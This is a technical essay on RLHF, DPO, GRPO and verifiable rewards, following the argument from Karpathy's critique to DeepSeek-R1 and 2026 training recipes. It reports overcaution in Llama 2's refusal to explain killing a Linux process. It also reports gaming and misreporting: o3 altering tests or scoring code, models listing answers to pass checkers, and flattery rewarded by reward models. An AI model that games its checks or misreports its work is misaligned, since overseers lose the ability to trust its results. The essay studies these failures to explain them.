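The imagined judges compare positions in the middle of a game. If they compared finished games, even a beginner could pick the winner by counting the board. Raters in RLHF do see finished answers, but for many questions a finished answer is still like a mid-game position, because what matters comes later, when the user runs the program or follows the advice. The analogy is weaker for a joke, where the listener's reaction is most of what matters.

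Human judgement of positions can also make a program stronger than the post suggests. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It evaluated positions with a formula that people had largely designed, and made up for the formula's errors by searching many moves ahead. Nobody managed to write a comparable formula for Go, so Karpathy is probably right about that game.

The thought experiment also leaves out the KL penalty, which developers use to keep the policy away from the strange positions in step 4. The penalty would have kept AlphaGo away from strange good moves too. If the imitating policy plays the best move in some position once in 10,000 times, a policy that always plays it there has a KL divergence of log 10,000, or 9.2, due to that move alone. Picking the best of 27,000 complete answers from a language model produces about the same divergence. AlphaGo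 could go that far from human play because the rules scored unfamiliar positions as reliably as familiar ones.

### A one-step problem

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Tülu language models, lists the formal differences between RLHF and ordinary reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action changes the state, and the policy then acts in the new state. In RLHF, the training program draws a prompt from a dataset, the policy writes an answer, and the reward model usually gives the whole answer a single score. The answer doesn't affect the next prompt. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, where a player pulls a lever, gets a payout and starts again.

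Treating each token as a separate action is equally correct, but the next state is then just the old text plus one token. No opponent replies, and the policy has nothing to learn about how its environment responds. Multi-turn conversations are an exception if developers train on them as a whole.

A single step can still involve a very hard choice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token answers, compared with roughly 10³⁶⁰ sequences of moves in Go. AlphaGo also received a single score at the end of each game, as RLHF does for each answer.

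If having only one step disqualified RLHF as reinforcement learning, it would also disqualify training on checked answers, which comes much closer to what Karpathy was asking for. When a program checks a language model's answer to a mathematics problem, the model also gets one prompt, writes one answer and receives one score. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes this as the same loop as RLHF.

By the textbook definition, RLHF is reinforcement learning. The policy samples an answer, receives a reward and becomes more likely to give answers that scored well. It learns from its own answers, including the bad ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that fine-tuning on examples gives the model a specific answer to copy, while RLHF shows it which kinds of answer are better and which to avoid.

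Finbarr Timbers, a former DeepMind researcher, considers that definition too broad to be useful, since even learning from labelled examples can fit it. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Finbarr Timbers on the "We are So Back" Era*, recorded in late 2024, he told Lambert that an interesting reinforcement learning problem requires exploration, in which the program discovers something it was not given. On that view, RLHF is "RL inspired fine tuning". Lambert largely agreed but noted that a reinforcement learning loss seemed to give slightly better results than the simpler alternatives.

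Exploration is a matter of degree, though. AlphaGo also started from imitation, and its starting policy already gave some probability to most of the moves it later preferred. The two policies differ in how far they can safely move from their starting points. That distance depends on the reward, so Timbers's objection leads back to Karpathy's other two claims.

### Reaching the same optimum with a classifier

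The best evidence that RLHF needs little reinforcement learning is that developers can aim for the same optimum without it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to do this by training the policy directly on human comparisons. The method, usually called DPO, needs no separate reward model, and the policy generates no new answers during training.

The derivation starts from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, p\*, which makes the reward of an answer y equal to β · log [ p\*(y) / p₀(y) ] + β · log Z, where p₀ is the starting policy. Computing Z would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, which is impractical for a language model. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels:

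r(a) − r(b) = β · log [ p\*(a) / p₀(a) ] − β · log [ p\*(b) / p₀(b) ]

The logistic function of this difference, written σ, is the chance that people prefer a to b. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy being trained, p, in place of p\* and adjust it until it predicts people's choices as well as possible. If someone chose answer w and rejected answer l, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β · log [ p(w) / p₀(w) ] − β · log [ p(l) / p₀(l) ] )

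This is the loss for training a reward model, with the change in the policy's own log-probabilities standing in for the reward model's scores.

In the earlier example, answers A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and people prefer C to A 88 per cent of the time. Before training, p equals p₀, so both ratios are 1 and the policy's probabilities imply an even split between A and C. At the optimum for β = 1, the probability of A falls from 0.60 to 0.28 and that of C rises from 0.10 to 0.34. The ratios are then about 0.46 and 3.4, and log 3.4 − log 0.46 is 2.0, so the policy's probabilities imply the 88 per cent preference for C.

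Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Surprising choices get more weight, as they do in reward model training. Without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

In the first experiment, a version of GPT-2 completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. Across 22 training runs of several methods, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. PPO's disadvantage in that case must have come from the optimisation.

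GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts better than the reference summaries about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO's. Human judges chose DPO's summaries over PPO's in 58 per cent of direct comparisons. On Anthropic's conversations, DPO did about as well as using a reward model to pick the best of 128 answers. But the team had no good PPO model for that task, and the largest models in the study had only six billion parameters.

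*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) names simplicity and more stable training as the method's main advantages. Its equivalence with RLHF assumes that the comparisons cover the answers the policy might give, but real datasets cover far fewer. When training lowers the probability of a rejected answer, some of that probability can shift to answers that appear in no comparison. PPO at least scores the policy's current answers, though the scores may be wrong. Rafailov and colleagues themselves wondered whether a slight decline in performance late in training on the conversations was a form of overoptimisation.

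DPO supports Timbers's view, because a policy trained only on a fixed set of comparisons cannot try new outputs and learn from the results. It shows how little reinforcement learning the task needs once developers fix the comparisons and keep the policy close to its starting point. But DPO is not evidence that human approval is the wrong target, because its derivation does not depend on the comparisons coming from people. The formulas would be the same if a rule ranked won games of Go above lost ones.

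Developers have not given up reinforcement learning for DPO. Lambert expected the exploration from generating answers during training to prove far more important than changes of style, as he wrote in Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* in May 2024. In his textbook, he now reports that reinforcement learning methods "continue to win out" over simpler ones, though he acknowledges that the benefit is hard to quantify. Timbers thought a developer could build ChatGPT with DPO, but did not see how to build o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, without reinforcement learning.

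### When approval is the goal

Karpathy's second claim, that what looks good to people is the wrong target, is strongest for problems with a correct answer. It is much weaker for tone, jokes and tact. If nobody finds a joke funny, no other test could show that it is good.

In *Lecture 9*, Lambert makes a broader version of this defence. Lambert points out that people value style and that it is hard to separate from content, in response to critics who used to dismiss RLHF as "just style". In before-and-after examples from the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models, preference training kept the facts but turned an unbroken block of prose into a definition followed by headings and lists. If RLHF makes a model more fun to use, Lambert argues, users have gained something whether or not its benchmark scores rise. In the lecture slides *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*,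 Lambert explains that human feedback was originally used because people can easily judge many goals that they could not write down as an exact reward function.

In his post, Karpathy asks how anyone could give an objective reward for four tasks, and this defence applies to some of them better than others. It works best for telling a joke. Summarising an article is partly a matter of taste, but a summary can also be false. An answer to a vague question about installing Python software should leave the user with working software, and a Java program rewritten in Python should behave like the original. For these last two tasks, approval is useful only as evidence that the software works as it should, which anyone with a computer could test directly.

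The defence has limits even for jokes and tact. Raters usually compare two answers to one prompt, without seeing what the model tells everyone else. A policy that always tells its best joke would do well in those comparisons, but would bore users who asked for a second one. Approval can also change after the conversation ends. Users in OpenAI's trials seemed to like the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and Lambert's lecture includes the case of a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. The model replied that this was "incredibly powerful", whereas a tactful friend might also have been kind but would have been worried.

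The people who give approval may also want different things than the people who use the model. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised second place on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, but that place belonged to an experimental version whose answers were long, enthusiastic and full of emojis. The public version behaved differently and later ranked far lower. Arena voters presumably reported their preferences honestly, but their votes on single comparisons were a poor guide to which model Meta should release.

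Finally, a reward model only predicts approval. Even if human laughter were exactly the right reward for a joke, the policy could still find jokes that the reward model scores too highly and nobody laughs at. Accepting approval as the goal therefore answers step 3 of Karpathy's argument but not step 4.

Preference training can also improve more than style. Lambert reports that the DPO stage of Tülu 3 raised scores in mathematics, coding and following instructions. But Qwen's developers reported in 2023 that DPO improved human ratings while lowering benchmark scores, and Olmo 3's developers released a version with better reasoning scores instead of the versions that did best on chat tests. Success seems to depend on the data and on when developers stop training.

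### Why choosing is easier than writing

Karpathy's favourite explanation for RLHF's success is that people can judge answers better than they can write them, which he calls the generator–discriminator gap. Few people could write a good poem about paperclips, but most could pick the best of several. Fine-tuning on human examples is limited by what people can write, while RLHF uses their ability to choose.

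A rough calculation shows how much a fallible judge can add. Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution. The better of two random answers is then on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the worse one is equally far below it. A judge who picks the better answer with probability q gains

0.56 · (2q − 1)

standard deviations on average. At an accuracy of 84 per cent, about what the agreement between InstructGPT's labellers implies if all pairs are equally hard, the gain is 0.38, although the judge has written nothing. Training on many such choices moves the whole distribution up, and further rounds can repeat the gain. This helps explain how OpenAI's models learned to write summaries that labellers preferred to human-written ones.

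Judging is also easier than doing in Go, and by a much wider margin, since a beginner can count the final board of a game between two champions. This remains true however strong the players become. With text, the advantage of judging over writing shrinks as answers get better, and it disappears when judges can no longer tell a good answer from a convincing bad one. RLHF can therefore train a policy to write better than its judges, but it cannot reliably train the policy to recognise a good answer better than they can.

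Karpathy suggests that RLHF also reduces made-up facts. A strong reward model can give invented claims a low score, so the policy learns to avoid guessing. InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3, but this reduction too depends on what the judges notice.

### How long training can last

The number of training steps is a poor measure of how much training a reward model can withstand. AlphaGo's self-play stage in 2016 took 10,000 updates, not vastly more than the few thousand Karpathy allows RLHF, and a single update can change a policy a lot or hardly at all. KL divergence is a better measure, but Karpathy's point still holds when training is measured that way.

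Lambert accepts this part of the criticism, saying in the lecture that optimising a proxy hard enough "always breaks it". He also distinguishes the problem from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones from the same task. An overoptimised policy gets higher scores from the reward model even on new prompts, while its answers become less useful. Testing the policy on held-out prompts with the same reward model therefore cannot reveal the problem.

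Lambert considers the KL penalty the main safeguard, but it works better against nonsense than against plausible mistakes. If the starting model writes a certain string once in a billion answers, a policy that always writes it incurs a penalty of β · log 10⁹, or about 21β. If the starting model already flatters users in one answer out of 20, the penalty for making every answer flattering can be as low as β · log 20, or about 3β. Flattery and padding incur smaller penalties than repeating "the", and they are also harder to notice.

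In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 Chat refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program, because it treated the request as violent. Lambert attributes such refusals, which people blamed on too much RLHF, largely to overly cautious developers who were using RLHF to make models safe, and notes that the problem soon faded. Developers who reward the wrong behaviour can change what they reward, but an exploit in the reward model is harder to fix because they have to find it first.

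Karpathy argues that new exploits will replace the old ones after relabelling. There is some support for this from Go, where new attackers kept finding ways past KataGo's defences. An RLHF policy resembles those attackers because it trains against another network and benefits from that network's errors.

To be useful, relabelling only has to correct the exploits that the policy can reach before the next round of labels. That was enough in the Atari games, even though the reward models were never perfect. Karpathy's limit of a few hundred or a few thousand steps therefore applies to one frozen reward model. With fresh labels, training can continue until the labels cost too much or the judges stop recognising the errors.

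### The missing demonstration

Karpathy ended the post by claiming that nobody had convincingly shown "production-grade *actual* RL" on a language model in an open domain and at scale. He attributed this to the difficulty of finding a reward that, like the outcome of a Go game, takes little compute to calculate and is "impossible to game". This slightly overstates the case for Go, since one adversary beat KataGo on a technicality in the scoring rules.

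The claim was a reasonable description of public results in August 2024. Researchers had trained language models with true rewards on narrow tasks, but the phrase "open domain" excludes those. In September 2024, however, a month after the post, OpenAI released a preview of o1 and said that it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning. Karpathy had expected that whoever solved the reward problem would have a real chance of building a model that beats people at open-ended problem solving. His enthusiasm for reinforcement learning later cooled, as The Decoder reported in *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning*.

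## Programs that check answers replace the reward model, 2024–2025

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. Before answering, the model writes out its reasoning in a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of words. Reinforcement learning made this reasoning more productive. o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on problems from the competitive programming site Codeforces. On the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, its score placed it among the country's top 500 students.

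CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted at the time that OpenAI had published little about the training. Outsiders could therefore only guess at the reward, but the results looked like those of a model trained on correct answers. According to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, human evaluators preferred the preview version to GPT-4o for coding, data analysis and mathematics, but preferred GPT-4o for personal writing.

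### Tülu 3 gives the method a name

Two months later the Allen Institute for AI published a complete recipe. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, kept the objective of RLHF, including its KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a program that checks the answer:

v(y) = 10 if answer y is correct, and 0 otherwise

The Tülu team called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Other researchers had already trained models this way on mathematics alone, but the Tülu team made it one stage in training a general assistant. They used about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems with known answers, and half were instructions with a condition that a short program can test, such as writing exactly three paragraphs.

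RLVR was the last training stage, after imitation and DPO, and its gains were modest. The eight-billion-parameter model's score rose from 84.3 to 87.6 per cent on grade-school problems and from 42.0 to 43.7 per cent on competition problems. The 405-billion-parameter model gained more on competition problems, rising from 59.9 to 67.3 per cent.

The team also tried adding a reward model's score to the checker's, but the results were noisier, and the checker worked better alone. However, the same kind of reward model worked better than a copy of the policy as the starting point for the value network. As with AlphaGo, errors in the value network do less harm than errors in the reward.

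Overoptimisation still occurred with checked rewards. When Lambert and colleagues weakened the KL penalty and the policy moved further from its starting point, its average score across all their tests usually fell. The checker could still mark grade-school arithmetic correctly, but it measured nothing else, so other skills could deteriorate without lowering the reward.

### One training step

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous when it released its model R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature* published that September, describes how R1 was trained. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm its researchers had introduced in 2024 as a simpler alternative to PPO.

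A training step starts with a problem whose answer is known. Lambert's *Lecture 5* uses the sum of all prime numbers below 20, which is 77. The policy writes a group of solutions, each with its working and a final answer in a marked place. A program extracts each final answer and compares it with 77, ignoring the working. A solution that counts 1 as a prime gives 78 and gets a reward of 0.

The algorithm then compares each solution's reward, rᵢ, with the rest of its group:

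Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The result is called the advantage. Suppose two of eight solutions are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct solution gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

The update makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, by increasing

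average over the group of min( wᵢ · Aᵢ , clip(wᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ) − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Here wᵢ is the probability the policy now gives to solution i, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the solution. This ratio starts at 1. Raising it beyond 1 + ε for a correct solution, or lowering it beyond 1 − ε for a wrong one, brings no further gain, which limits how far one batch can move the policy. The last term is the KL penalty, measured from a reference policy p_ref. Every token in a solution gets the solution's advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution also becomes more likely, as does a blunder in a won game of Go.

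If a share c of the group is correct, the formula for the advantage simplifies to √((1 − c)/c) for correct solutions and −√(c/(1 − c)) for wrong ones. For a group of eight, that gives:

| Correct solutions | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Total upward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
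| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A correct solution changes the model more when most others in its group are wrong. If a group's solutions are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from them, because no solution's score differs from the group's mean. Lambert reports that many developers therefore test problems in advance and keep those that the model solves about 20 to 80 per cent of the time. Olmo 3's developers also dropped all-right and all-wrong groups during training and refilled the batch with other groups.

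The starting policy must therefore sometimes succeed. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a group of 16 solutions will contain no correct one 98 per cent of the time. AlphaGo Zero did not have this difficulty even when it played at random, since one side wins every game of Go.

GRPO has no value network. Instead of a network's estimate of the chance of success, it subtracts the group's mean reward, which comes from actual results. Guo and colleagues explain that a value network is usually about as large as the policy, and that it would have to predict success from unfinished reasoning that the model may later reverse.

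The choice of algorithm seems to matter less than the reward. In DeepSeek's test on competition problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common setting that partly replaces the final result with the value network's estimates. PPO nearly caught up when the team used those estimates only as a baseline to subtract from that result.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with no imitation stage after pretraining. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own markers. The reward had two parts of equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for following this format.

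In each of 10,400 steps, the policy generated 16 solutions to each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions. This is slightly more than the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Training took around 198 hours on 512 graphics processors and would have cost about $202,000 at rental prices, not counting pretraining.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and taking its most common answer out of 64 raised this to 86.7. On the hardest level of a standard set of competition problems, accuracy went from about 55 to 90 per cent. Solutions grew much longer during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common, although the model was not directly rewarded for checking its work. The base model's pretraining data contained plenty of mathematical reasoning, including some web pages with answers from OpenAI's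 models, so researchers still dispute how much of this ability was new.

Guo and colleagues avoided using neural reward models to score final answers or individual steps on reasoning tasks, because they had found such models "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". Retraining a reward model to keep up with the policy would also have taken a lot of computing and complicated the process. Karpathy had described the same difficulties five months earlier.

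The KL penalty was small (β = 0.001), and the team replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the policy's movement without limiting how far it could eventually go. Letting the policy move that freely would have been riskier with a frozen reward model.

R1-Zero was an awkward assistant, however. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and it did poorly at writing and general questions.

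### The last 400 steps

DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, by alternating imitation with reinforcement learning. The next table shows its results at each stage. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval approximate human preferences by having a language model compare each answer with a reference model's answer.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9% | 53.6% | 24.7% |
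| Imitation of a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0% | 77.0% | 50.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards | 74.0% | 73.2% | 55.8% |
| Imitation of about 800,000 selected examples | 78.1% | 75.6% | 62.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with mixed rewards | 79.8% | 92.3% | 87.6% |

In the first reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek added a bonus for the share of words in the right language. The bonus slightly lowered coding scores in a test on a smaller model, but DeepSeek kept it because it makes the output easier for people to read.

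The team used preference rewards only in the final 400 of the last stage's 1,700 steps. Two reward models scored answers to general requests, one for helpfulness and one for safety, while programs continued to check the mathematics and code. The helpfulness model had learned from 66,000 pairs of answers compared by DeepSeek-V3 instead of human raters. To limit known biases, the team asked DeepSeek-V3 about each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled, discarded pairs it judged nearly equal, and kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall.

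The 400-step limit was a precaution against reward hacking. When the team trained against the helpfulness model in an experiment, the reward score kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says the order of the stages matters because preference rewards were workable only after earlier training had made the model's reasoning solid.

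Most of the improvement in this stage was on the two preference benchmarks. The scores may somewhat overstate the improvement, because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format. But R1 also did well with human voters, sharing first place in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking a week after its release.

### How the new reward compares with winning at Go

In Go, the rules alone determine who won. For a mathematics problem, someone has to work out the answer first, and the checker compares the model's answer with it. Human judgement is still needed, but once per problem instead of once per answer. Programming problems are checked with tests instead of an answer key. Codeforces and a similar site, AtCoder, do not publish their tests, so DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generate tests for 7,655 of the sites' problems. The team then removed tests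 that rejected correct programs and selected ones that caught incorrect programs.

Comparing two numbers takes almost no computing, like counting a Go board. Running a program takes longer but needs no large network in memory. Writing the solutions takes the most computing. Lambert reports that Olmo 3 used 5 to 14 times as much for this as for updating the policy. Tests of large software projects can be slow enough to hold up training, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks. On a benchmark of real software bugs, R1 fixed 49.2 per cent, compared with 42.0 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, a much smaller improvement than in mathematics.

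The checker's main advantage is that it works equally well on unfamiliar solutions. A model can reach the correct answer, 77, by a route no human would take and still get full credit, which a reward model trained on ordinary solutions might not give. But the final answer must be in a form the program can check. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Even formulas can be hard to check because the same formula can be written in many ways.

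Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, tested a widely used answer-matching program on equations, matrices and other complex answers. They collected 168 cases in which it disagreed with OpenAI's o3 about whether an answer matched the key. Human labels showed that o3 was right in 94 per cent of them. The sample contains only disagreements, so it doesn't measure how often the program fails overall. When a checker rejects a correct answer, that answer will usually get a negative advantage, so training pushes the model away from a good solution. Using a language model as the checker fixes many of these errors but makes the reward depend on a learned network again. Its task is easier than a reward model's, though, because it is given the right answer.

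The new reward differs most from the reward in Go in its relation to the goal. A Go program is meant to win, so rewarding wins rewards the goal itself. Developers already have the answers to the training problems and want a model that can solve other problems, so correct answers in training are a proxy. It seems to be a good proxy within mathematics. R1 solved about 75 per cent of the problems on the 2025 AIME, which took place after its training. The proxy is weaker for code, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong, and models have since learned to exploit gaps in the tests.

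### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Simplifying 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gives 1/4, which is correct, so an answer-matching program would reward this invalid method as much as a valid one. But crossing out the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong, and a model that used this method would lose reward on most other fractions. Over many problems, methods that work only by luck tend to earn less reward than valid ones.

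The rewards for blind guessing also cancel out. On a question with four options, two of eight guesses will be correct on average, and each gets the +1.73 from the earlier example. But the correct letter changes from question to question, so the rewards don't consistently favor any one letter.

Multiple-choice questions offer a shortcut that works reliably, so its effect does not cancel out. Aggarwal and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-235B an abstract algebra question with ten possible answers, and it found the right one by working backwards from the options. Without the options, it made false assumptions and missed a valid case. Across a set of mathematics and engineering questions, removing the options lowered Qwen3-235B's score from 69.3 to 55.6 per cent and o3's from 69.1 to 62.9 per cent. Some decline is natural because producing an answer is harder than picking one, but the faulty reasoning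 suggests that the options had also been hiding weaknesses.

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. Aggarwal's team got their best results when they left such questions out and used a strong language model to check the answers. A proof checker would be stricter because it examines every step, but the model would have to write its argument in a formal language.

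### How training recipes combine the two rewards in 2026

Developers usually train a model with more than one kind of reward. Lambert, whose lecture covers models released up to April 2026, says a clean division between RLHF and RLVR is useful for teaching but rare in practice. Most of the public detail comes from developers who release their models' weights.

One way to combine them is to let the prompt determine the reward. DeepSeek wrote the reward for R1's last stage as

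reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

The checker scores answers to mathematics problems, a reward model scores poems, and the language bonus can apply to both. Keeping the two scores separate avoids the noise that the Tülu team found when they added a reward model's score to the checker's on the same answer. Developers can also use the two methods in separate parts of training. The Tülu team trained Tülu 3 on preferences first and checked answers afterwards, and NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano, released in December 2025, with both RLVR in several environments and RLHF.

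For MiMo-V2-Flash, from the same month, Xiaomi trained a specialist model for each of several areas, such as mathematics, code and search, and then trained a single model to match them. The specialists score every token of that model's answers, which gives it far more feedback than a single score at the end. In principle, each specialist can learn from whatever reward suits its subject.

According to Lambert, developers who train only on single-turn mathematics usually drop the KL penalty, because checked rewards remain more reliable during long training. Developers have begun using the penalty again to keep training stable for agents that carry out long tasks with tools, such as Cursor's coding model Composer 2.

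Aggarwal and colleagues at Meta built a better reward model by training a language model to judge answers and rewarding it when a program confirmed its verdict. Unlike an ordinary reward model, this judge reasons in writing before it decides. It then compared several of the policy's answers at a time, and its judgements became the policy's reward. On mathematics and physics problems, and on instructions that no program could check, the resulting policies did better than ones trained with an ordinary reward model or a rule-based checker. The judge worked best when it had trained on answers from the policy it would score, and it then gave better results than a larger model that had only received instructions on how to judge.

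## Models that exploit the checker, 2025–2026

A checker gives the right reward only if the answers that pass are good, but buggy programs and faulty reasoning can also pass. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as a loss of information. The checker reduces an answer to a pass or a fail, so a valid proof and an invented argument can get the same score. A pass is therefore a proxy for a good answer too, and the harm it does depends on how often wrong answers pass and which ones do.

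### How many rewarded answers are wrong

Suppose a model solves a problem in 5 per cent of its attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 2 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 are right and 950 are wrong. The checker accepts the 50 right answers and 19 of the wrong ones, so 19 of the 69 rewarded attempts, or 28 per cent, are wrong. If a share c of attempts is right and the checker accepts a share f of the wrong ones, the general formula is

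share of rewarded attempts that are wrong = (1 − c) · f / [ c + (1 − c) · f ]

With f still at 2 per cent, the result depends heavily on how hard the problem is:

| Attempts that are right | Rewarded attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 20% | 7% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 95% |

The same checker does almost no harm on easy problems but is almost useless on the hardest ones. Developers who drop problems that the model solves less than 20 per cent of the time, to avoid groups with no correct solution, also avoid the worst results in this table.

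### Random and systematic errors

The effect on training depends on the kind of error. Suppose first that the errors are random, so that any wrong answer has a 2 per cent chance of passing each time, regardless of its content. A wrong answer then earns 0.02 on average and a right one earns 1. Training is noisier than with a perfect checker, but it still favours right answers, and no particular mistake earns more than any other. As the model improves, it moves up the table, and wrong answers make up a smaller share of those rewarded.

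Suppose that all 19 accepted errors come from one trick that always passes. The other 981 attempts are genuine, and 50 of them succeed, so the average reward is about 0.05 for a genuine attempt and 1 for the trick. In a simplified version of training, each approach's share of the next round's attempts equals its share of the current round's rewards. The trick then makes up 28 per cent of attempts and 88 per cent of rewards in the second round, and 99 per cent of rewards in the third. This assumes that genuine attempts do not improve, but even if half of them succeeded in the second round, the trick would still account for 43 per cent of that round's rewards.

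GRPO can make checker exploitation worse on hard problems, where a group may contain only one accepted solution. That solution gets the largest advantage, so if it exploited the checker, all of the group's positive reinforcement goes to the exploit.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when rewards rise while right answers become rarer. Let p be the chance that the checker accepts an answer, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The chance of a right answer is p · (1 − q), which falls whenever

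p · (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) · (growth rate of p)

Suppose, for example, that the share of answers passing the checker rises from 50 to 60 per cent, while the share of those passing answers that are wrong rises from 20 to 40 per cent. The average reward goes up by 10 points, but right answers fall from 40 to 36 per cent of the total.

Two things determine whether q grows. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so a large share tends to get larger. Each update also changes weights that affect every kind of answer, so a step that favours right answers over rejected ones may favour accepted errors even more, or may make them less likely. In a simulated task, right answers became steadily rarer when errors initially made up half of the accepted answers. At 30 per cent, right answers became more common at first and then rarer. At 10 per cent, training increased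 both the reward and the number of right answers.

Moya and colleagues also tested a small language model, a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2. It had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the grading program checked only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were correct and the earlier ones were wrong. The team first fine-tuned the model on an equal mix of copied hints and correct answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. On new problems, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of the trained model's answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. Few real tasks offer such an obvious exploit, so this is close to a worst case.

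### Coding and research tasks

The first widely noticed cases involved agents that write and run code, because such agents can sometimes change the test instead of passing it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. It reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30 per cent of runs on a set of AI research tasks, but only 0.7 per cent on a broader set of software tasks. The model could see the scoring code on the research tasks, which probably explains much of the difference. Reported exploits include altering tests or scoring code, and ending a program early so that it appears to have passed.

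These tests used finished models, so they show that the models cheat but not that training on checked rewards caused it. Newer models still cheat. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating that METR had recorded for any public model in one standard set-up.

### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

A model can also exploit a checker without altering it. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles about trains. The model sees a description of several trains, is told which ones go east, and has to write a logical rule that explains the pattern, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual checker applies the rule to the same trains and compares the results with the correct directions. A model can therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, although the task asks for a general pattern.

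To catch such answers, the researchers gave the trains and cars new names and checked each answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of old names fails. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second.

The GPT-5 family and Olmo 3 took shortcuts, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, which the researchers classed as not trained with RLVR, took none. Across all models, there were 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels of the benchmark and 458 on the ten harder levels. GPT-5-mini took none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high, so not all of the extra thinking went into finding the rule. Some answers hid the list inside what looked like a rule.

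The two groups of models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so this comparison alone cannot identify the cause. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same base model with Olmo 3's training method and changed only the checker. With the usual checker, the rewards and the scores on the renamed puzzles began to diverge midway through training, and the gap kept widening. With the renaming check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that models can learn shortcuts from a flawed checker, although it comes from a single kind of puzzle.

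### Following the format and ignoring the question

Half of Tülu 3's prompts for RLVR were instructions with a condition that a short program can test. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studies what such a program misses. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave an explanation that language-model judges rated 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The program gave this reply full marks, although the judges rated it 2 out of 10.

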